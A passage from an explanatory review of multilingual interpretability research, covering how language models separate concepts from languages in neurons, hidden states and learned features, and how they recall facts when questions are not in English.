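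For the combination-only neuron, m is 1. Its average is 2 for earthquakes and 0 for joy, so C is +1 and −1. Its average is also 2 for Spanish and 0 for English, so L is +1 and −1. For earthquakes in Spanish, m + C + L is 3 but the true value is 4, so R is +1. In the other three cells, R is −1, −1 and +1. Squaring each part and summing over the four cells gives 4 for the concept, 4 for the language and 4 for the combination, which add up to 12, the neuron's total squared variation around its mean.

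| Neuron | Concept | Language | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept neuron | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Language neuron | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Additive mixed neuron | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Combination-only neuron | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If a neuron responds only to earthquakes in Spanish, a test with two concepts and two languages will still attribute two thirds of the variation in its response to separate effects of earthquakes and Spanish. A small combination share in such a test is therefore weak evidence that a neuron responds to concept and language separately.

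The problem is smaller when the test includes more concepts and languages. With 101 concepts and 135 languages, a neuron that responds to one concept in one language would have a combination share of 98%. If it responded to that concept in half of the languages, its concept and combination shares would each be about half. If it responded in two thirds of the languages, its concept share would be about two thirds and its combination share about one third.

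### Concepts and languages in a translation model

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, ran a test with these dimensions on a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model. The test used 101 basic words, such as "water" and "night", in 135 languages. For each word, Mathewson averaged the hidden state at the end of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source text, over the word's tokens. This gives a list of 1,024 numbers, and the division works as before, with the squares summed over all 1,024.

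| Input | Concept | Language | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| The word in an English sentence | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |

In the second row, each foreign word appears in the same English sentence, "I saw a ___ near the river". This shared context makes the languages look alike, so 3.8% probably understates how much the language matters in ordinary text. The combination share hardly changes.

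Mathewson then subtracted each language's average from the values for all of its words, a step called centring. This removes the effect of language alone but keeps any effect of the combination of concept and language. In the earthquake example, the additive neuron averages 3 in Spanish and 1 in English, so centring turns its values of 4, 2, 2, 0 into 1, 1, −1, −1, which is the pattern of a concept neuron. The combination-only neuron's values of 4, 0, 0, 0 become 2, 0, −2, 0, which still depend on the language.

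To measure the effect, Mathewson divided the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between translations of the same concept. For single words, this ratio was 1.15 before centring, hardly above the 1.01 obtained after shuffling the concept labels within each language. Centring raised it to 2.46. Subtracting one overall average from all languages raised it to only 1.76, so the full gain depends on treating each language separately. Spelling doesn't explain the result, because the ratio rose to 2.60 when Mathewson compared only translations written in different scripts.

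The remaining 30% is partly systematic. If a language's word for "man" departs from the pattern, its word for "woman" tends to depart in a similar direction. The average correlation between such departures was 0.23 for 15 related pairs of single words and about zero for seven unrelated pairs, such as "stone" and "sleep". Some departures may reflect differences in meaning. Of the eight groups of words, pronouns, which languages divide up in different ways, were the least similar across languages, and terms for people were the most similar.

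Each concept is represented by only one word in each language, so any apparent combination of concept and language also includes whatever is peculiar to that word, such as how the model splits it into tokens or whether it has a second meaning. English "bark", for example, can refer to part of a tree or the sound a dog makes, while its translation may refer only to the part of a tree. Mathewson suggests using complete sentences in each language. Using several sentences per concept would help to separate a stable combination of concept and language from the quirks of one input.

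The percentages also don't show what individual units do. If every unit responded to one concept in two thirds of the languages, the shares would be about 66%, 0.3% and 33%, close to those for words in the English sentence. A network in which some units respond to a concept in all languages and others only to one concept in one language could produce similar shares. Moreover, the 1,024 numbers are coordinates of the hidden state, to which many neurons contribute. Rotating this space would change every coordinate but not the three totals. Mathewson leaves individual neurons to future work. Running the same calculation on each feed-forward neuron separately would show directly how many are shared, language-bound or mixed.

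### Language in every layer

Where a model keeps information about language affects where to look for mixed units. A common view is that the first and last layers deal with particular languages and the middle layers mostly with content. Much of the evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who recorded how often each neuron in Llama 2 was active on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. They rescaled a neuron's activation frequencies in the different languages so that they add up to 1, and computed the entropy

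H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the rescaled frequency for language k. With seven languages and natural logarithms, a neuron that is active equally often in all of them has an entropy of 1.95. One that is active on 60% of Spanish tokens and 2% of tokens in each other language has an entropy of 0.75. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided that they were also active often enough in at least one language.

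In the 70-billion-parameter model, "often enough" meant on more than 51.5% of tokens. The method therefore finds neurons that respond to a language across topics. It can't find a neuron for earthquakes in Spanish, because such a neuron would be inactive on nearly all Spanish text. The neurons it finds often respond to more than one language, since the lists for the seven languages have 34,527 entries in total but only about 23,000 different neurons. The Chinese and Japanese lists share about a quarter of their neurons, perhaps because the two languages share many characters.

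About 7,000 of the neurons are in the second layer, roughly a quarter of that layer. Layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, but each of the last four has more than 1,000. English has 836 neurons in all, while every other language has about 5,000 or 6,000. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early neurons bring different languages into a common form and that the late ones turn the result back into words.

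Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, answer their title's question with "Everywhere". They studied Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers, and averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each sentence. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on each layer to identify about 200 languages from these averages. The F1 score was between 0.88 and 0.91 in every layer.

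In another experiment, Martins and Dunn took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and computed the average state for each language. In every layer, at least 96.5% of the sentences in each language were closer to their own language's average than to the other two. They conclude that language, rather than content, is the main factor organising the states.

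The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The sentences are translations of one another, so the three averages have the same content and differ only in language. A sentence can therefore be closest to its own language's average even if most of its state represents content. If content varied equally in all 2,048 dimensions of the state, a gap between two language averages about a tenth as long as the typical content vector would be enough to classify 99% of sentences correctly. Real states are less evenly spread, but a small gap can still be enough. A fairer test would be whether a Spanish sentence is closer to its Portuguese translation or to a different Spanish sentence.

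The distances also depend on the kind of text. Martins and Dunn tested 70 short strings from news sites that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). From layer 4 onwards the strings were mostly closer to Spanish, which Martins and Dunn interpret as a preference for Spanish, but in layer 8, 77% were closer to Portuguese. In layer 15, every string was closest to French, even those that followed a sentence in plain Spanish or Portuguese. The averages from parliamentary speeches seem to be a poor reference for short phrases from the news.

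The classifier is better evidence, and it shows that the middle layers still contain information about the language. This is compatible with Tang and colleagues' results because the hidden state is a running total. If neurons in the second layer add a signal for Spanish, the signal stays in the state until something cancels it, even if no neuron in layers 5 to 47 adds to it. A weak preference for Spanish in thousands of neurons could also help the classifier without putting any of them in the lowest 1% by entropy. The middle layers may therefore have few neurons devoted to a language and still contain information about the concept and the language together, which a mixed unit needs.

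### Neurons for a relation, tested beyond English

Ablation can show whether a unit found in one language matters in others. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* used English questions to find 3,000 neurons for each relation. The search resembles the one for concept neurons in BLOOM, but compares questions about one relation with questions about 11 others. Ablating the neurons lowered accuracy in nearly all the languages tested, at least in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The test used 50 new questions per relation, about subjects that had not appeared in the search, so the drop can't come from neurons for particular landmarks or people.

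The 13-billion-parameter version gave similar results for many relations, but not for the relation between a landmark and its country. Switching off the neurons for that relation reduced accuracy in English to zero, but the model could still answer in German. The researchers infer that the model handles some relations in a language-specific way, which would mean that those neurons matter for the relation in some languages only.

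Another explanation is that the model has backup neurons for German. Across the 12 relations, the 7-billion-parameter model still answered 103 English questions with the top 1,000 neurons switched off but not with all 3,000 off. When only the other 2,000 were off, it failed on 25 of these questions. Either group was enough for the remaining 78. The neurons for a landmark's country might likewise contribute to German answers without being necessary for them. Measuring how much the probability of the correct German answer changes, and not only whether the answer is still correct, would help to distinguish a neuron with a backup from one that plays no part in German.

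The neurons are also not as specific as their name suggests. In the 13-billion-parameter model, switching off the neurons for a landmark's country also lowered accuracy on several other relations that involve places. In the smaller model, 2,053 of the 3,000 neurons for a person's mother are also neurons for a person's father, though much of this overlap may be because the questions are largely about the same celebrities. Switching off random neurons made little difference in English, but there was no similar control in Japanese or Chinese, where the model was already much less accurate. Some of the drop in those languages could therefore reflect general damage.

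The search used only English questions, so it could find neurons that work in English, whether or not they also work in other languages, but it would miss any that work only in German. Repeating the search in German and testing the resulting neurons in English would show whether the exception holds in both directions. If German answers depended on neurons that English could do without, the relation would have language-specific neurons in both languages. If the neurons found in German also mattered in English, the two languages would share some neurons, and English would depend on additional ones.

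## Changing the concept and the language separately

If a model always represented a concept together with its language, nobody could change one without changing the other. In BLOOM, neurons found in Spanish text eventually produced English text, which suggested that the two can be separated, but that experiment didn't control the output language. Two other experiments did. One copied whole hidden states between runs of Llama 2, and the other swapped learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

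### Copying a state from one translation to another

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 translate single words. A typical prompt gives five German words with their Italian translations, then a sixth German word, the label "Italiano" and an opening quotation mark. The next token should begin the Italian word. Any correct translation counts, such as "magasin" or "boutique" for "shop" in French.

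Suppose that one run translates "book" from German to Italian and another translates "lemon" from French to Chinese. Dumas and colleagues saved the hidden state at the final quotation mark after one layer of the Italian run. They pasted it into the same layer of the Chinese run, which then continued to its answer. They repeated this for every layer, with 200 pairs of prompts:

| Layer of the copied state | Most probable answer | Concept comes from | Language comes from |
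|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | Chinese run | Chinese run |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian | Chinese run | Italian run |
| 16–31 | "book" in Italian | Italian run | Italian run |

The answer in the middle row, "limone", is not correct for either prompt. At that depth, the state at the quotation mark apparently specifies Italian but not yet the word, so the remaining layers take "lemon" from the Chinese run's prompt. Before layer 12, the state contains nothing specific to the task, since pasting in states from prompts that paired random words in random languages did no harm. The "limone" stage was weaker in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, perhaps because these models compute the language and the concept in overlapping layers.

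The order alone doesn't show that the model represents the concept and the language separately. The model might convert "citron" into a state for *lemon* that is the same for every input language, then express it in the output language. Or it might form a state for *lemon-in-French* and apply a mapping specific to French-to-Italian translation. Both designs could produce "limone", but with ten languages, the first needs ten mappings into words and the second needs ninety.

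To get the remaining combination, "book" in Chinese, Dumas and colleagues copied the state at the last token of the word being translated, instead of the state at the quotation mark, and replaced it in all later layers too. When they started at any layer up to 15, the Chinese run produced "book" in Chinese. They describe its probability as very high, but show the probabilities in a layer-by-layer plot rather than a table. Starting after layer 15 was too late, because information about the original word had already reached the quotation mark. They had now changed the concept and the language separately. However, a model with a separate mapping for German and Chinese could also pass this test.

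### Averaging a concept over several languages

To distinguish the two designs, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for "book" from five prompts with different input and output languages, and pasted the average into the Chinese run. If a state is the sum of a concept part z(C) and a language part z(l), the average over k languages is

(1/k) Σ z(C, lᵢ) = z(C) + (1/k) Σ z(lᵢ)

Averaging across the five languages leaves the concept intact. The probability of "book" in Chinese rose above its level with a single source prompt. If each language had its own unrelated code for "book", the average would be a blend of five codes that no mapping from a particular language should be able to decode, and the probability should have fallen. It also rose in five other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Aya 23, a model trained specifically to be multilingual.

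To test whether averaging helped simply by removing noise, Dumas and colleagues averaged over five prompts with different examples but the same pair of languages. The probability did not rise, so the gain depends on mixing languages. They compare the effect to a majority vote, in which languages that represent the concept well outweigh those that don't.

This result rules out unrelated codes, but it suggests that the states are not a pure sum of a concept part and a language part. If every language contributed the same concept part, averaging over languages should help no more than averaging over examples. The extra gain suggests that each state also has a part specific to the combination of concept and language, which averaging over languages shrinks. For single words in Mathewson's translation model, the concept accounted for about one and a half times as much variation as this combination.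 If the combination parts are roughly independent, averaging over five languages would cut their variation to a fifth, and the concept would account for over seven times as much.

The design was also flawed because one of the five input languages was Chinese, so the average included a state taken from the Chinese word for "book", which was the answer. Körner and colleagues avoided this by excluding English and both languages of the receiving prompt from the average. They also required the whole word to be correct, since a first token can fit both "organ" and "organizer". Averaged states still worked well in EuroLLM, so the flaw probably doesn't explain the main result.

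The improvement had limits, though. With Russian or Chinese as the output language, the averaged states never did better than ordinary translation from English. For the rarest words, they did worse than ordinary translation from French or Spanish into English. Some of the gains came from the model copying the source word less often. For example, it normally copied the French word "tour" into English, but with the averaged state it wrote "tower".

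Sándor (2025), in *Decomposing the activations of Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether states in Llama 3.1 8B are the sum of a language vector and a concept vector. Averaging states over many concepts gave a vector for each language, and averaging over languages gave a vector for each concept. Subtracting one language's vector and adding another's changed the output language. Swapping concept vectors in the same way changed the concept, and both swaps worked together in a single run. But Sándor found no clear subspace, or limited set of directions, that contained all the language vectors or all the concept vectors. With only 123 concepts and 13 languages, the search could easily have missed one.

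All these tests use single words, mostly names of things one can picture. Dumas and colleagues also pasted averaged states into prompts that asked for a definition, and the model's definitions were about as good as usual. They did not test words such as "Waldeinsamkeit", German for the feeling of being alone in the woods, where the concept might depend more on its language. Other researchers have used similar patching to study how models recall facts, which translating a word does not require.

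### Three swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They studied learned features rather than single neurons because a neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. The likely reason, according to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) in *circuit-tracer*, is that a model has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons.

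Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward blocks using 30 million features, with few active at a time. They named each feature after the texts that activate it. For each prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to the answer and to one another, and removed the features with little influence. The graph describes the substitute network, so they tested it by changing features in Claude itself:

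| What they swapped | Where | Replacement | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Final token, middle layers | "Synonym" features for "antonym" features | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Word | The token for "small", early layers | Heat features for size features | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Final token, first few layers | One language's cues for another's | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

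The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, which is good evidence that the model uses a common code for the operation and the word in all three languages. In the first swap, Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their normal activation, and the answer changed only at about four times. That threshold was similar in all three languages, as one would expect if the swap acts on the same mechanism. But this result doesn't show that the features would be enough at their normal strength.

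The groups they labelled multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs, so a feature can be active in three languages without mattering equally in each. Neither figure estimates how much of Claude is shared across languages, because the 27 features were selected as multilingual.

Near the output, the graphs contain multilingual features for saying "large" and also features for saying a particular word in a particular language, such as "big" in Chinese. The latter combine concept and language, and some such step is unavoidable because the output word depends on both. The model relies on these combined features less in English, since the multilingual features promote "large" or "big" more strongly than the French or Chinese word. The features for an English quotation mark also suppress a feature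 that promotes "large" in Romance languages and inhibits it in English. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude uses genuinely multilingual features but outputs English by default.

The step from "small" and "antonym" to "large" seems to work by changing what the attention blocks attend to, which the case study's graphs don't represent. Lindsey and colleagues also say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are the successes. The three swaps therefore show that Claude can treat the operation, the word and the language separately, but not that it usually does.

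### Sharing in larger and smaller models

As a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues recorded the features active on paragraphs about many topics and on their French and Chinese translations. For each pair of languages and each layer, they computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of active features, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The difference between the models was especially clear for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. But each model has its own set of learned features, so some of the difference could come from how finely each set divides up the same content.

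The measure also depends on length. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports more overlap for longer texts, which could mean that stray activations accumulate or that the model understands a text better as it goes on. The researchers compared the first and last sentences of English and French paragraphs. Last sentences shared more features with their translations than first sentences did, while unrelated last sentences shared fewer features than unrelated first sentences. Accumulating stray activations should not produce this pattern, so better understanding fits the results better. Because overlap varies with length, figures from sentences are not comparable with figures from paragraphs.

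In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations published a review of replications that included a graph of the French prompt in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Features in the middle layers were active across the most languages, whether English made up 20% or 90% of the training text. The same pattern appeared in a model trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English, so shared features don't require English as an intermediate language.

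Harrasse and colleagues call the shared middle layers a property of the architecture. Their 4-layer models did not have these shared layers, which they attribute to depth. But those models were also trained on simple children's stories instead of web text, so either the depth or the training data could explain the difference.

They also changed the output language by suppressing a small set of features in the last layers and replacing them with the features for another language. These late features get their language information from the early layers. Early features that indicate the *output* language appeared after an opening quotation mark, as in Claude, but not consistently elsewhere. The language swap in Claude may therefore have worked partly because all the prompts end in a quotation mark.

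Changing the language may also involve changing more than one thing. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports that models set the word order of a translation before they choose words in the target language. Some attention heads respond to the change in word order but hardly to which language is involved. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a study of why models switch language by accident, finds small groups of neurons that track the intended language. It describes maintaining the language and representing the meaning as two interacting processes, which is a weaker claim than saying they are independent.

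### Separable directions and mixed neurons

None of the swaps in Llama 2 or Claude shows that individual neurons encode concept and language separately. A hidden state or a learned feature involves many neurons, which together can represent the two separately even if each neuron encodes both.

Two neurons are enough to demonstrate this. Let c be 3 for earthquakes and 1 for joy, and let l be 1 for Spanish and 0 for English. One neuron has the activation c + l and the other c − l:

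| Neuron | Earthquake, Spanish | Earthquake, English | Joy, Spanish | Joy, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c + l | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| c − l | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Both neurons are additive mixed units, since each responds to the topic and the language. But half their sum is c and half their difference is l. The next layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can compute either quantity as easily as if a single neuron encoded it.

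Changing Spanish to English while keeping the topic fixed moves the pair from (4, 2) to (3, 3). Changing earthquakes to joy while keeping the language fixed moves it from (4, 2) to (2, 0). Each change alters both neurons but affects only the intended variable. Ablating the second neuron by setting it to zero affects both variables. The pair becomes (4, 0), which the next layer decodes as c = 2 and l = 2, so the topic is now halfway between earthquakes and joy, and the signal for Spanish has doubled. Someone who studied only this neuron would conclude that the model cannot separate topic from language.

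Neurons that each respond to a concept in only one language can still support a shared concept. If one neuron responds only to earthquakes in Spanish and another only to earthquakes in English, their sum indicates earthquakes in either language. A state copied from a later layer would then carry the concept in a form common to both languages, even though no earlier neuron did. The patching results are therefore compatible with the small overlap between languages' concept neurons in BLOOM.

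Learned features can lead to the opposite mistake. Transcoders are trained to keep few features active at once, so a transcoder may assign one feature to a combination that the model represents as a sum. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" a model's geometry in this way. For addition, other work found numbers arranged along a helix, while the attribution graphs contained separate features for particular combinations of digits. The feature for "big" in Chinese might likewise be a by-product of the method. Comparing the vectors that such features add to the hidden state could test this. If the difference between "big" in Chinese and "big" in French matches the difference between "cold" in Chinese and "cold" in French, the model is probably adding a concept and a language, and the combined feature exists only in the transcoder.

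## How a fact is recalled when the question is not in English

A model can translate "lemon" into Chinese without knowing any facts about lemons, but to name the main religion of Thailand, it has to connect the country with Buddhism. If the question is in Spanish, it also has to recognise "Tailandia" and write "budismo". A wrong answer could come from any of these steps, and researchers disagree about which one usually fails.

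### From Thailand to Buddhism

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) traces how three models recall facts in English and ten other languages. XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion) are decoder-only models, which process text from left to right and predict the next token. mT5 (3.7 billion) is an encoder-decoder, in which one half of the network processes the question and the other half generates the answer.

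Earlier studies of English models divide recall into three steps. For the Spanish prompt "La religión principal de Tailandia es", the feed-forward blocks in the early layers first add facts about Thailand to the hidden state at the last token of "Tailandia", a step known as subject enrichment. Information about the relation (main religion) and the subject then travels to the last token of the prompt, "es", where the model predicts the next word. Finally, the later layers extract the one fact needed to complete the prompt.

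Fierro and colleagues found most of this sequence in every language they analysed. In causal tracing, restoring the feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token recovered much of the answer's score in EuroLLM and mT5. XGLM showed no such effect, even in English. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject impaired recall most in the later layers of all three models.

Extraction varied more between languages. In the decoder-only models, attention blocks did most of the extraction in English, whereas feed-forward blocks did it in most other languages, often before any attention block had produced the answer. Late-layer neurons may therefore matter more for an answer in Spanish than for the same answer in English.

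### An English instruction and a Spanish subject

Fierro and colleagues tested when the relation and the language reach the last token by copying the state at the last token of an English prompt into the same layer of a prompt in another language. Two of their tests would work as follows with the Thai example.

In one test, the English prompt has the same relation but a different subject, such as "The main religion in Italy is". If the Spanish run then produces "Buddhism", the pasted state has supplied the language, while the country still comes from the Spanish prompt. In the other test, the English prompt has the same subject but a different relation, such as "The official language of Thailand is". If the Spanish run produces "tailandés" (Thai), the pasted state has supplied the relation but not yet the language. The table gives the percentage of prompt pairs with each result:

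| Language of the receiving prompt | "Buddhism", EuroLLM | "Buddhism", mT5 | "Tailandés", EuroLLM | "Tailandés", mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 34.2 | 21.5 | 41.7 | 0.8 |
| Turkish | 25.4 | 26.2 | 56.9 | 2.9 |
| Russian | 63.5 | 36.1 | 61.7 | 6.3 |
| Korean | 75.7 | 32.3 | 71.4 | 2.4 |
| Arabic | 65.7 | 31.9 | 52.8 | 1.9 |
| Vietnamese | 16.1 | 20.2 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

In EuroLLM and XGLM, states from the middle layers gave the "tailandés" result and states from later layers gave the "Buddhism" result, so the relation reaches the last token before the language does. In mT5, both arrive at about the same depth, and "tailandés" rarely appears. Fierro and colleagues suggest that mT5 doesn't need to collect them in stages because its decoder can attend to the encoder's final representation of the question at every layer.

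Dumas and colleagues found that Llama 2 determined the output language before the concept when it translated single words. This is compatible with the reverse order in fact recall, because a translation prompt specifies no relation except "the same thing in Italian", so the language is most of the instruction. Fierro and colleagues likewise treat the state at the last token as an instruction that specifies what to look up and which language to answer in.

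They call the representations of the subject and the relation largely language-independent because the model can apply an English instruction to a country it has read about in Russian or Korean. They call extraction language-specific because it starts only after information about the output language has arrived. Extraction therefore depends on the output language, but the same neurons could still carry it out for several languages.

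The evidence for a common subject representation is good but uneven. The "Buddhism" result appeared in only about a third of the Spanish pairs, compared with three quarters of the Korean pairs, although Spanish is much closer to English. One reason may be that the tests used only facts that EuroLLM recalled correctly. There were 1,913 of these in Spanish but 308 in Korean, so the Korean facts were probably the easiest ones. The low Vietnamese figures are less surprising, since EuroLLM's training did not cover Vietnamese.

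These tests left out wrong answers, so they can't explain why models fail, but one result hints at a cause. When the two prompts shared a relation, pasting in the English state at a middle layer sometimes made the correct answer in the other language more probable. The model had apparently built a weaker version of the relation from the original prompt than from English.

### Right answers that disappear in the last layers

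Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers in *Lost in Multilinguality*. (This is not the Wang of *Sharing Matters*.) They built KLAR, a dataset of 2,619 facts covering 20 relations in 17 languages. Each question ends with "The answer is:" so that the model has to give the answer next. They removed relations with several right answers, such as a country's neighbours. They also required the whole answer to be correct, because a wrong answer can start correctly. For example, when asked in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, BLOOM starts with the first character of "Antarctica" but answers "South America".

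The logit lens converts a middle layer's state into word probabilities as if it were the last layer's. It shows that when the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answers a non-English question correctly, the right answer starts to rise in the probability ranking around layer 12, both in English and in the question's language. From layer 28 of 32, the English word falls while the word in the question's language keeps rising. The same pattern appears in BLOOM-560M between layers 15 and 19 of its 24.

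When the model answers wrongly, its middle layers look much the same as when it answers correctly, but near the final layer a wrong answer in the question's language ranks above the right one. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 has "Ottawa" in its middle layers and then writes "Toronto" in Chinese. Asked in Spanish for the capital of the Netherlands, it goes from "Amsterdam" to "La Haya" (The Hague). Wang and colleagues conclude that the model fails mainly when converting from a shared space to the target language.

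Their choice of errors biases the result towards this conclusion, because they analysed only questions that the model answers correctly in English, which excluded the facts it hasn't learned. Their curves are also averages, so they don't show what fraction of the errors follow this pattern.

"Conversion" is probably also the wrong word for this error, because Toronto is a different city, not a poor translation of "Ottawa". If the last layers only translated, we would expect garbled or missing versions of "Ottawa". They may instead add associations of their own, such as a link between Canada and Toronto in Chinese text. A neuron that added such an association would be a mixed unit.

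As a remedy, Wang and colleagues replaced the last layers with a single linear function, f(h) = Wh + b, that maps the state at layer 30 in Llama 2 (layer 21 in BLOOM) directly to the output. They fitted one function per language, using 25 correctly answered facts per relation. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. Fine-tuning on the same number of facts gave 72.3% in Llama 2 and 31.7% in BLOOM.

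The net reduction in errors is only about one sixth. Either a linear function is a crude substitute for the last layers, or most of the errors arise in earlier layers.

Other work confirms that naming the answer in the right language is a separate difficulty from recalling the fact. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) finds that a model's consistency between two languages is almost always lower than its success at matching the answer's names in those languages. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model asked in another language that uses the Latin script gives the right answer in English instead of translating it.

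### Recall that never gets started

The question about Thailand comes from Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*. Their dataset has 2,862 entries, with the same 477 facts in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. They studied Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and expected it to give the answer as the next token after a phrase such as "The main religion in Thailand is".

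With the logit lens, "religion" appears as the top prediction at the last token around layer 16. "Buddhism" replaces it by about layer 21, and the remaining layers translate "Buddhism" into the language of the question. The model often fails to complete this sequence, and it answered only 21.3% of the questions correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the right English answer was the top prediction around layer 21 but was lost afterwards. In the other 78.3%, the right answer was never the top prediction in either language.

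Lu and colleagues therefore attribute most errors to weak recall, while Wang and colleagues attribute them to conversion. Much of the disagreement arises because they counted different errors. Requiring a correct answer in English removes many of the recall failures from the sample. They also used different prompts. A model can continue "The main religion in Thailand is" with "a" or "the", whereas "The answer is:" leaves less room for other continuations. Some of the 78.3% may be failures to give a one-word answer, which don't show whether the model can recall the fact.

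They designed a separate repair for each kind of error. To improve conversion, they averaged the model's states on prompts that ask it to translate a word, subtracted its average states on factual prompts, and added the difference at layer 21:

Δ = mean(translation prompts) − mean(factual prompts)

This raised the model's chance of giving the right final answer from 39.6% to 67.7% when it already had the right English answer. To improve recall, the researchers averaged the states from prompts that begin with five solved examples, doubled the average, and added it at layer 3 of a prompt without examples. The word for the relation and the right English answer then both reached the last token more often.

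Both vectors are the same for every relation and language. Together they raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, and by 37.6 in the language with the lowest accuracy. This gain was far larger than the linear function's, but accuracy also started much lower. Neither vector contains the answer to any particular question, so the model must have had many of the facts already. However, five solved examples also show what form the answer should take, so the recall vector may work partly by making the model more likely to answer with a single word. Giving the model the five examples directly worked better than adding the vector.

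As further evidence of a conversion problem, Lu and colleagues report that the model correctly translated 56.1% of the answers when given the English word, but answered only 21.3% of the factual questions correctly. But since it failed to translate nearly half of the answers, even perfect recall in English would leave many questions answered wrongly.

English may also not be the only route to the answer. If the 39.6% conversion rate held for the whole dataset, only about half of the correct answers would have had the English word ranked first beforehand. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from a test set and averages over languages. In BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced, Wang and colleagues decoded the middle layers into a mixture of English, French, Spanish and German. Llama was trained mostly on English, so the English words in its middle layers may only be the nearest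 words to a shared representation.

### A right set of neurons and a wrong turn

The same wrong word can come from failures at different depths in the model. In the two-step question about Anna Faris, Sun and colleagues traced the Italian answer "Toronto" to misdirected attention, an error that occurs before the model starts to produce an answer. The Canadian example from KLAR also ends in "Toronto", but the right city was present until the last layers.

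There is strong evidence that the model uses the same heads across languages. Of the ten most important heads, 70% were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic, and switching off the top 40 brought accuracy close to zero. Sun and colleagues report that one head directs the model to the neurons for the United States in English and to those for Canada in Italian. They could also change the output language separately. Turning on Chinese-specific neurons and turning down Italian-specific ones made the model answer an Italian question correctly in Chinese.

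The evidence that these heads cause the gap between languages is weaker. Training the top 40 heads on Japanese examples raised average accuracy by 3.3 points, but training the 100 lowest-ranked heads raised it by 2.2 points, so about two thirds of the gain doesn't depend on choosing the right heads.

Training also did not close most of the gaps. English accuracy rose by 4.4 points, more than in any other language except Japanese, the training language. The gap between English and Italian grew from 3.1 to 5.4 points, and the gaps for Chinese, Arabic, Polish, Hebrew and Vietnamese also grew. The method seems to have made the model better at two-step questions in general. It had fewer side effects than training the whole model, which improved Japanese slightly more but cut English accuracy from 23.0% to 12.3%.

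Even before training, the model answered only 23.0% of these questions correctly in English and 20.0% in Italian. Most of its Italian errors were therefore on questions it also got wrong in English, so a misdirected Italian attention head can't be the main cause of those errors.

### Neurons that move a state between spaces

If a model recalls facts in a shared space, it has to move a Japanese question into that space and move the answer back out. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) look for individual feed-forward neurons that do this in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

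They represent a language's own space by the average of its hidden states on 1,000 sentences, computed separately for each layer. For the shared space, they average the states for English sentences and their translations. Each neuron then gets a score for how far it moves a state towards one of these averages:

score = average of [cos(h + av, C) − cos(h, C)]

where h is the state just before the feed-forward block, av is what the neuron adds to it, C is the target average, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Suppose h is (1, 0) and C points along (1, 1). A neuron that adds (0, 0.5) raises the cosine from 0.71 to 0.95, so it scores 0.24 on that sentence.

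The search covered layers 1 to 20 for neurons that move states towards the shared average ("Type-1") and layers 21 to 32 for neurons that move them towards the language's own average ("Type-2"). It kept the top 1,000 of each type for every language, about 0.2% of the model's neurons. Most Type-2 neurons are in the last layer, and the highest-scoring ones tend to respond to their own language. Type-1 neurons are much less specific to one language. Dutch and Italian share about 860 of their 1,000, and Japanese and Korean share about 675.

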